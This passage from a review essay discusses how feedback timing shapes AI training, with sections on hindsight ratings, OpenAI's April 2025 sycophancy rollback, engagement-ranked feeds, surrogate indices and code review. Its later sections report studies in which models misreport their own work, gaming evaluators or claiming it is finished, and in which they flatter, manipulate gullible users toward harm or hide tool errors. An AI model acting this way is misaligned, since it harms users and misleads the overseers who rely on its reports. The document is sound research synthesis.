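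The judges in training were language models too. To check them, the team had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the model's preference matched the majority's in all ten. Its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample. A judge that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it on all ten about once in 18 attempts. The check also used simple shopping scenarios, where people can easily agree, so it provides little reason to trust a model's opinion of how a student will feel about a course two years later.

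The course experiment didn't ask for such an opinion. Its courses had features such as a certificate, a mentor or a period of access, and the chatbot's task was to find one with the feature that the student required. Whether a course has a certificate is a fact that anyone can state in a sentence on the day of enrolment. Whether the certificate leads to a job depends on the student and the labour market, and may take years to become clear. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture outcomes that develop in several stages. (Rewarding outcomes has a risk of its own, which is that a model may achieve them by means nobody would have approved.)

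The researchers also report a failure that can occur even when the simulator is accurate. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A ($950) and B ($770) had them, and the list did not specify whether option C ($584) did. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight claimed that only A met the requirement. The customer bought A and found that the racks did adjust, so the simulated outcome exposed no mistake. The true utility was 770/950 = 0.81, but the customer never learned that she could have saved $180. Partial hindsight therefore penalizes false claims about the product someone buys but can miss false claims about the others. Oracle hindsight could reveal the cheaper option, but in real life a student rarely finds out how a course she didn't take would have gone.

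### Second ratings from real life

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected hindsight feedback from people using chatbots for their own purposes. They built BITE, a browser extension that recognises conversations on nine topics, including shopping, travel and homework, and asks the user to rate them. It then watches for an email on the same topic with similar wording, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about a trip. When one appears, BITE shows the user the earlier conversation and asks for new ratings.

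Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations and obtained both ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. One participant relied on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy and passed it on to colleagues with complete confidence. A rating at the end of the chat could not have reflected the mistake, because the participant learned that the policy had been repealed only when a colleague pointed it out.

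The direction matches the shopping experiment, but the study is too small to establish much. The 71 pairs came from eight people, so one or two unusually critical participants could account for much of the pattern. Of the five qualities compared, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and it would not have been significant after a standard correction for making five comparisons. About 69% of the conversations were about homework, and only 9.6%, or about 17, were about shopping.

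The study also did not measure whether the advice had worked, since the email showed only that something relevant might have happened. Gebreegziabher and colleagues note that people may have revised their ratings because of hindsight bias, the tendency to feel afterwards that one should have known all along. They add that repeated questions may also make people more critical. A comparison group that gave second ratings at random times, with no related event, would have helped separate these effects. The study shows that researchers can collect such ratings in everyday life, but nobody used them to train a model.

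A much larger trial shows why the comparison group matters. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. One group discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. They rated its benefit about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than those who had not followed it.

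People who had chatted about hobbies and followed a suggestion from that chat reported the same extra point, so the point does not prove that the advice was good, though a trainer might reward the model as if it did. Overall, personal advice produced no lasting gain in well-being over the control conversations. People who follow advice may tend to feel better anyway, or to say they do. A late rating removes the need to predict the outcome but does not show what caused it, which is the credit assignment problem from the first section.

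The trial also found an early effect opposite to the one in the shopping experiment. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Rewarding the model for users' immediate mood would have penalised it for raising difficult subjects, so early signals can undervalue advice as well as overvalue it.

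People learn from outcomes when they see them promptly. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants saw the correct answer after each question and adjusted how much they relied on a chatbot based on its accuracy. According to the paper, feedback on financial, dietary or career advice may be slower and less clear.

Sometimes the user never sees the outcome. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small language models every night on attempts that a separate model had judged successful from simulated users' reactions. In a shopping task, the users knew whether the purchase was right. With the best version of the method, four of five models performed nearly as well for two weeks as they did when trained on true outcomes, though the benefit faded by day 60. In a customer-service task, the users saw the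 conversation but not the database the agent was supposed to change. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Asking these customers later would not have helped unless they could also see the database.

Advertising companies already train systems on real outcomes that arrive late, though these systems usually choose which advertisements or products to show rather than write advice. *DMRL* (2026) describes how researchers handle the delay. A customer who buys a week after clicking is at first recorded as not having bought, so some methods correct for labels recorded too early. Others predict the later outcome from early behaviour, which reintroduces the risk of rewarding a faulty prediction. The choice of outcome also matters. A purchase is a real outcome that is easy to record and valuable to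 the seller, but the misled customers in Liang and colleagues' experiment made purchases too. A company that rewarded its chatbot for completed sales would have rewarded the false claims about 8K.

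## Chatbots and social feeds trained on users' immediate reactions

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to apologise to a friend may never learn how things would have gone with better advice, whereas a shopper discovers that she bought the wrong television when she plugs it in. An evening on a social feed has no clear result. Companies still collect enormous numbers of reactions to these services, including thumbs-up clicks, replies and return visits. Training on this feedback is tempting because it is nearly free and comes from the product's actual users.

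### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *Sycophancy* is the usual name for excessive agreement or flattery by an AI model. The rollout finished on Friday, and by Sunday the company could see a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

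OpenAI trains its chat models on several weighted reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

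For example, suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the older signals and 0.5 on users' clicks, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If clicks make up 20% of the total reward, the honest reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each raise the weight of clicks by 20 percentage points would therefore look harmless when tested separately but reverse the ranking when combined.

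OpenAI had tested the combined model too. Its standard evaluations, run before any user saw the model, generally looked good. It then ran an *A/B test*, which gives a new version to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else, and these users seemed to like the model. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI also had no launch test that measured sycophancy. It went with the test results over the testers' impressions and shipped the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

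The A/B test was a weak check for flattery. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage. If people click thumbs-up when a chatbot flatters them, a model trained on those clicks will do well in a test that counts them. The testers' impressions were the only evidence from a different source.

OpenAI was more definite about the cause in a shorter account published a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. There it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the later account, it said only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the update with and without the new signal, so the incident fits the theory that immediate ratings reward flattery but doesn't show how much of the flattery they caused.

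After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when the A/B results look good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early. These changes affect how the company checks a finished model. In its first account, OpenAI also promised to change the training signal to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not explain in either account how it would measure that.

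### Training on simulated thumbs

Five months before the incident, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had tested the effects of training chatbots on this kind of feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developers had already trained it to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, learns from single replies marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs data, where the user has no second reply to compare. The team trained the model on the ratings, collected ratings of the new version, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

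The experiments used four settings. In one, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it well if it supported them. In another, users asked about politics and liked answers that agreed with them. In a third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and gave better ratings later in the conversation if they had gone ahead. In the last, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see.

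Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four. The therapist encouraged drug use and violence, and the booking assistant falsely said the booking had gone through. The simulated customers rated the assistant well for this. Similarly, the customers in Kongsilp's experiment thanked an agent that had failed to change the database.

Not everyone would reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the team repeated that setting with a mixed population. Most of the simulated users now gave sensible ratings, but a minority remained "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Each user's background information hinted at which group they belonged to, for example by implying that they were gullible or depended heavily on the therapist. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour only with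 them. The result held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

A chatbot that behaved the same way with everyone could not earn the highest reward in this population, because whatever pleased the 2% would displease the rest. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart can please both. The problem is smaller with paid raters, because a model usually knows nothing about the contractor who will rate its reply and so can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. A user's own messages reveal a good deal about the person giving the feedback.

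Harm that affects only 2% of users is easy to miss. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain two of theirs on average, and about one such sample in eight would contain none. Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy and toxic language on their trained models. Many scores barely changed, and when 2% of users were gameable, the therapist model's scores did not differ from the original model's. OpenAI's evaluation results had also looked good, because none of the evaluations tracked sycophancy.

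Two fixes worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to stop harmful replies in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on public tests, so it looked safer than it was. The team also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training, which reduced the harm in several settings. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying but began to talk people out of travelling, with remarks about the weather in New York. This was harder for the filter to detect, and a customer who gives up on the trip never discovers that the booking tool was broken.

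Work cited by Williams and colleagues suggests that using longer horizons to correct for feedback that comes too early could make manipulation worse, because a model rewarded for a user's approval over many exchanges has more opportunity to change what the user approves of. Their own trials with conversations of up to ten steps were inconclusive because the training became unstable.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the team concedes that some were unrealistic, particularly those who enjoyed the harmful thing they had been unsure about. The models were small even by 2024 standards, although the harm also appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The experiments show that this kind of training finds and exploits bad ratings when some users give them. Experiments on people would be needed to show whether real users do.

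### What flattery earns, and what it does to the listener

One such study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026), first measured how common flattery was in 11 widely used models. When asked for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned 49% more often than people did. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

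Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel of this kind and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The team had set up the chatbot either to be about as sycophantic as commercial products or not to be sycophantic.

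| | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The figures compare people who got the sycophantic replies with those who got the others. The effects were about the same size whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, and whether or not participants believed a person had written it. Labeling replies as AI-written would therefore probably not help much.

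Participants nonetheless preferred the flattering version, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In the preprint of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants rated it 9% higher in quality, both for an imagined quarrel and for the live chats. Training can exploit a difference this small, which one user would hardly notice, because it is consistent across many conversations.

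The ratings also leave out the other person in a quarrel, such as a friend who never receives an apology. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and contained less about how that person might see things. Asking the user again in a month would capture what the user has learned since, but not the friend's opinion.

The study measured what people said they were willing to do immediately after reading or chatting. It did not check whether they later apologised, so any effect on conduct is an inference. In the live experiment, the researchers asked for fairly ambiguous conflicts and no outsider judged who was at fault, so some participants who came away feeling more in the right may have been correct. The imagined quarrels did have a verdict, but it came from a Reddit forum that had heard only one side, which is a reasonable standard for blatant cases but a less reliable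 one for others.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies have trained on users' reactions for much longer than chatbot companies have. Their ranking systems predict what each user will do with a post, such as reply, share it or linger over it, and put the posts with the highest weighted predictions at the top. This method, called *engagement-based ranking*, treats behaviour as evidence of preference, so one way to test it is to ask users directly what they prefer.

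*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking algorithm with the latest tweets from accounts users followed. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each of them. They also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them.

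Overall, users liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better than those in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets expressed much more anger (0.47 standard deviations, and 0.75 among political tweets) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24), and they left readers with a lower opinion of that side. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. A company that looked only at time spent would have seen an improvement and missed users' dislike of the political tweets.

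Milli and colleagues also ranked tweets by users' answers instead of by engagement. They picked the ten best-rated of the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, which gave a feed with less anger and less partisan content. Most of the reduction came from dropping tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Because there were only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, the result is weak evidence of what a platform could do with its full supply. But it illustrates a limit of asking people what they want, since they may want a feed that flatters their side.

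The survey answers were also immediate reactions, though more considered than clicks. A person who has just read a tweet doesn't know how a year of such tweets will affect their mood or opinions. The audit covered each feed at only one moment, and its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

In a follow-up study on X, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined which reactions cause this problem. They asked 715 American users in autumn 2024 about their basic values, such as tradition or concern for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the algorithm promoted among those posts correlated slightly negatively with the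 users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat study the Republicans' figure was slightly positive.

Likes and reposts agreed with people's values, but replies agreed much less, and Democrats' replies tended slightly against their values, presumably because people also reply to posts that annoy them. Code that Twitter released in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If X still used similar weights, it would have counted many arguments as signs of interest. Epstein and colleagues present this as a likely mechanism that still needs an experiment, and they had only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Not every mismatch is a fault, since a feed that never showed people anything contrary to their values would have problems of its own. Still, the finding suggests a simple improvement,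 which is to give less weight to the reactions that agree least with what people say they value.

### Forecasting the late outcome from early signals

Platforms care about late outcomes, particularly whether users are still there in six months. But they run thousands of experiments a year, most lasting two weeks or less, so they have to forecast those outcomes. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out a widely used method that combines several early signals into one prediction, called a surrogate index. Medical researchers had long used single early signs for the same purpose, for instance judging a cancer drug by tumour size when the outcome of interest was survival.

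The method needs two sets of data. The first is an experiment in which some users get a new version of the product, and which records early signals S, such as visits in the first week. The second consists of older records that contain both the early signals and the late outcome Y. Let X stand for facts about users that the change cannot affect, such as their age. Then

Surrogate index μ(s, x) = average of Y among past users with S = s and X = x

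Estimated late effect = average index with the new version − average index with the old version

If the relationship is linear, this means multiplying the change in each early signal by that signal's coefficient in the old records and adding the results.

The estimate is right under three conditions. First, users must get the new version at random, or in a way that adjusting for X can correct. Second, under the *surrogacy* condition, the new version must affect the late outcome only through the early signals. More exactly, once S and X are known, a user's version must not help predict Y. Third, the link between early signals and late outcome must be the same in the experiment as in the old records. Random assignment satisfies the first condition. The data just described cannot show whether the second holds, because they include no user whose version and late outcome are both known.

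Suppose an app's old records show that a user's chance of staying for six months is 0.20 plus 0.05 for each weekly session. A new ranking raises the average from 4 sessions to 6, so the company forecasts that retention will rise from 0.40 to 0.50. But the ranking gets the extra sessions by showing posts that start arguments. People come back to reply, and many gradually tire of the app. If this fatigue puts retention 0.15 below the forecast, the true figure is 0.35, a loss of 0.05 instead of a gain of 0.10. Statisticians call such a reversal the *surrogate paradox*.

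Adding more signals can improve the forecast. Suppose users hide one post a week on average under the old ranking, however often they visit, and each hidden post is associated with a 0.05 drop in retention. The formula is then 0.25 + 0.05 × sessions − 0.05 × hidden posts, which still gives 0.40 for the old ranking. If users hide four posts a week under the new ranking, the forecast is 0.25 + 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.35, which is correct. This works only if the harm leaves some early trace and the company records it. A person who becomes more convinced that they were right in a quarrel may leave no trace.

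The records can also mislead without the harm. People with a lot of free time visit often and also tend to stay, so part of the 0.05 may reflect free time. If an extra session adds only 0.02, the new ranking gains 0.04 before any harm is subtracted, less than half the forecast. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes this as a separate way for surrogacy to fail, one that can occur even when the whole effect passes through the early signals.

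### When the forecast works, and how firms check it

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California, where researchers had followed participants for nine years. They hid the later results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them from Riverside's early results and the records of three other sites. With six quarters of data, the estimate came close to the true effect on employment. Conditions were close to ideal, because the early signals included employment itself and the other sites had run much the same programme.

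The method has also done well when companies used it to choose whom to target. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the method's estimates with 18 months of actual revenue and found no detectable difference after the first month. By contrast, a targeting rule trained directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably outperform the company's existing approach.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* by Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) describes what platforms have learned from such checks, based on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of the experts thought that a change that looks good early seldom turns out to be harmful. At Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. It was often hard to improve on the simplest forecast, which uses the early effect on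 a measure to predict the later effect on the same measure. However, two months is not very long, and the exceptions the experts listed include changes to content quality.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only its more relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Less activity after two years |
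| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |

Flattery seems closer to these cases than to a typical Netflix test, because it also makes the product more attractive now but may make it worse. This is an analogy, since nobody has published a two-year experiment on a sycophantic chatbot.

To check a surrogate, firms let some experiments run for months and see whether the early forecast would have led to the same decisions as the final result. The workshop concluded that nothing can replace these long experiments. Past records alone are a poor guide. In a 21-month experiment on the radio service Pandora, several sophisticated methods that relied on past records misjudged the long-run effect of more advertising, and sometimes got its direction wrong.

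If the people who get the new version in a long experiment happen to be unusually keen users, their early and late figures will both be high, and the early signal will seem to predict the late one even if the change did nothing. Firms can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment's users into two halves and comparing the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other, because chance differences in one half don't carry over to the other. A harder problem is that few firms have enough long experiments, and those they have are unrepresentative because teams tend to stop obviously bad changes early.

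OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, so a six-month trial of one version would usually end after that version had been replaced. Sigerson and colleagues find that a surrogate is reliable only for changes similar to those it was tested on, and a new way of training a model may not resemble any earlier change.

Training on a surrogate is riskier than using one to judge a finished product. One workshop participant gave the example of a firm that finds that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so it starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises but no longer predicts activity on day 60. This is another case of Goodhart's law. A person had to think of this trick, but reinforcement learning is likely to find such tricks without anyone looking for them.

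Even a perfect forecast would predict only the outcome the company chose. Rewarding retention has the same flaw as rewarding completed sales, because people also return to things that are bad for them. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the chatbot that flattered them. If they were still returning six months later, a reward for long-term retention would favour flattery too.

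## Answers and software that reviewers cannot fully check

Raters who check an answer about a document, or a short program, already have all the information they need to judge it correctly, though they may lack the time or skill to do so. Raters who judge a flattering response have less to work with, because they cannot look up how the user's friendships will turn out.

### Wrong answers that pass inspection

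Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran what they describe as the first systematic study of this problem with human evaluators. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two possible answers to a question, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, during which they could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

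The known answers came from slower checks. Several people with no time limit had settled the answer to each reading question. The programming problems had an average of 34 *unit tests* each, which run a program on a particular input and check its output.

The team trained models with 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. A task-specific one imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and a general one learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded programs that passed the problem's two easiest tests. They based this on a pilot study, in which evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. This reward agreed with individual evaluators almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each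 other.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted | Mistaken verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The arrows run from before training to after it. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so the extra approval went mostly to wrong outputs. The column on wrong outputs covers only questions that the model got wrong both times. With the task-specific reward, evaluators made more mistakes after training than they would have by tossing a coin. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless.

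The trained reading model chose quotations selectively or invented more convincing evidence, and it no longer contradicted itself partway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. On one problem, the original model had put its main check in a short, separate function, where evaluators easily found the mistake. The trained model used nested loops and conditions without separate functions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests. The program passed all of those tests but only 26.8% of the problem's full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

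The word "mislead" in the paper's title may be too strong here. The programming reward consisted of two tests, so unreadable code earned nothing extra. Clarity more likely declined because nothing rewarded it, like the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The evaluators were misled either way, but if this explanation is right, also rewarding readability might prevent some of the harm.

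Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers. Those models became more correct, and their remaining mistakes fooled people far less often. The models were therefore able to improve, but the flawed reward had prevented it. A detector that examined the models' internals almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on flawed programs from the models trained with the flawed reward.

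The models were small and are now old. An evaluator with a whole day would also have caught more errors. But a time limit is realistic, because companies need many thousands of ratings and most raters can't spend a day on each.

### When the rater sees only part of the work

The passage in the reading task would take about 15 minutes to read at ordinary speed, so evaluators with three minutes could read about a fifth of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what RLHF does when raters see only part of what happened. This is common when a model browses the web or runs commands, because the user usually sees the reply but not the steps behind it.

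In their model, the rater sees partial records, forms beliefs about what probably happened, and prefers the record with the higher expected value under those beliefs. RLHF then favours the policy whose records look best. In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the researchers, used childhood chores to explain how this goes wrong. In *deceptive inflation*, a boy who would rather play outside sweeps dirt under the couch so that his parents think the house is cleaner than it is. In *overjustification*, he carries his broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents see him working. They then have a more accurate idea of his efforts, but the cleaning takes longer and he keeps blocking the television.

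Lang and colleagues take their examples from software installation. Suppose an assistant tries to install a program and fails half the time. Success is worth 10 to the user, a failure with a visible error message is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because it will cause confusion later. The assistant can hide a failure by suppressing the error message. A user who sees no message thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant never tried, which would be worth 0. The user therefore values a hidden failure at −1.2 rather than −6.

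| | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Errors shown | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 | 3 |
| Errors hidden | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 4.4 |

RLHF would teach the assistant to hide errors unless the user thought that silence meant a hidden failure more than two thirds of the time.

Suspicion can also lead RLHF to favour the worse behaviour. Suppose a second program always installs correctly but prints nothing, and a suspicious user thinks there is only a 30% chance that the assistant installed it. The silent installation is worth 10, but the user values it at only 3. The assistant could instead print a long log, which proves that it did the work but wastes the user's time, so the result is worth 8 and the user values it at 8. RLHF would favour the long log unless the user's trust rose above 80%. Suspicion therefore prevents the first failure but can cause this one,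 so neither suspicion nor trust is safe in general.

Lang and colleagues prove that these two failures cover every case of a certain kind. For each sequence of events, the *overestimation error* is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which it falls short, or zero. Averaging over everything a policy does gives

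Apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has more overestimation than the truly best policy and looks better to the rater. It shows overjustification if it has less underestimation than the truly best policy and a lower true value. If RLHF finds a policy that looks better than the truly best one but has a lower true value, the gap between its apparent and true values must be larger than the best policy's. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation or both, so it meets at least one of the definitions. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a fixed link between what happens and what the rater sees.

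If trainers knew exactly what raters conclude from each partial record, they could correct for it. In simulated versions of the installation examples, this correction led to the truly best policy in three of four cases, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. But some information is missing from the ratings. A successful installation leaves the same record whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so comparisons can't show how much the user minds suppression. Real raters' beliefs also differ and are hard to measure. As a simpler option, Lang and colleagues mention combining many cheap ratings of partial records with a few expensive ratings of full ones.

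### Code that passes its tests

Software developers can replace raters with unit tests, which provide a verifiable reward that a confident explanation can't change. But tests check what code does now, and its owners also care how easy it will be to change in six months. If a programmer copies an existing function instead of reusing it, the tests can still pass. Months later, a colleague might fix a bug in one copy without noticing that the other has the same bug.

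Experienced maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, often anticipate this kind of trouble. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with human review. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its attempts and found none that a project could have accepted without more work.

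Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had problems with documentation, and one got the main function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original tasks took on average. The code therefore had some value, but scoring it only by passed tests would have counted it as finished.

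METR's larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), had actual maintainers review the code. A PR, or *pull request*, is a proposed change to a project's code, and *merging* it means accepting it. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real software problems. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each change.

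The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored an average of 24 points lower with maintainers than on the tests, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed. Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy or ignored a project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the reported problem.

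The choice of measure can affect which model looks better. METR measured the length of a task by how long it takes a person, and estimated the length at which a given model has a 50% chance of completing the task.

| | Judged by tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

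These estimates are rough because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length, so the first two models may not really differ in either column. But METR also found that GPT-5 wrote code of substantially lower quality than Anthropic's models, which a developer who compared them only on tests would miss.

Tests can also reject correct code. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, tests from real pull requests are sometimes too strict because they were written to check one particular change rather than every acceptable solution. A model trained on such a test could lose reward for good code. METR looked for overly strict tests in a small sample and found them in only one of 27 problems.

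These results don't prove that training on tests caused the models' poor code quality. Each model had a single attempt, whereas people usually revise their changes after a maintainer comments. METR expects better instructions would fix many of the problems and doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. It also found only weak evidence that test scores were improving faster than maintainers' verdicts.

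Newer models may do better, but a benchmark that the AI company Cognition released in June 2026 suggests that maintainers' standards remain harder to meet than ordinary tests. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a post on a software company's blog, reports that more than 20 maintainers supplied the acceptance criteria and that the leading model, Claude Opus 4.8, met them only 13.4% of the time on the hardest tasks. This result can't be compared directly with METR's, because the tasks differ and Cognition selected these for their difficulty.

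A maintainer's verdict is still foresight feedback. METR's reviewers worked on private copies of old versions of the projects, so nobody used the code afterwards or found out how well it aged. A company could measure a delayed outcome by tracking how often its programmers later *revert*, or undo, a change. This measure would be incomplete, because awkward code can stay in a project for years and slow down everyone who works on it.

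### Work that models report as finished

On a large task, the person in charge may not read the code and may rely on the model's own summary. In April 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, in which its researcher Ryan Greenblatt described his experience of this, mainly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He wrote that the models often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program could not easily check.

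In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to *asynchronous* code, which can do other work while waiting for a slow operation. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they ran the old code. In its report, the model described the result as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it answered that it had not.

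In a case much like Lang and colleagues' installation example, a model ran a script to set up new computers, and the script printed errors. The model reported that the job was done, and Greenblatt discovered the failure only when he tried to use the machines.

Greenblatt thinks the main cause is the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. A model loses reward if it attempts a difficult part and visibly fails, but the grader may not notice if the model leaves that part out without saying so. Training would then reinforce omissions and reassuring summaries. In his experience, the models tended to skip parts that were difficult and hard to check with a program, as this explanation predicts. He doubts that the models plan to deceive and suspects that they learned a collection of habits that earned reward in training.

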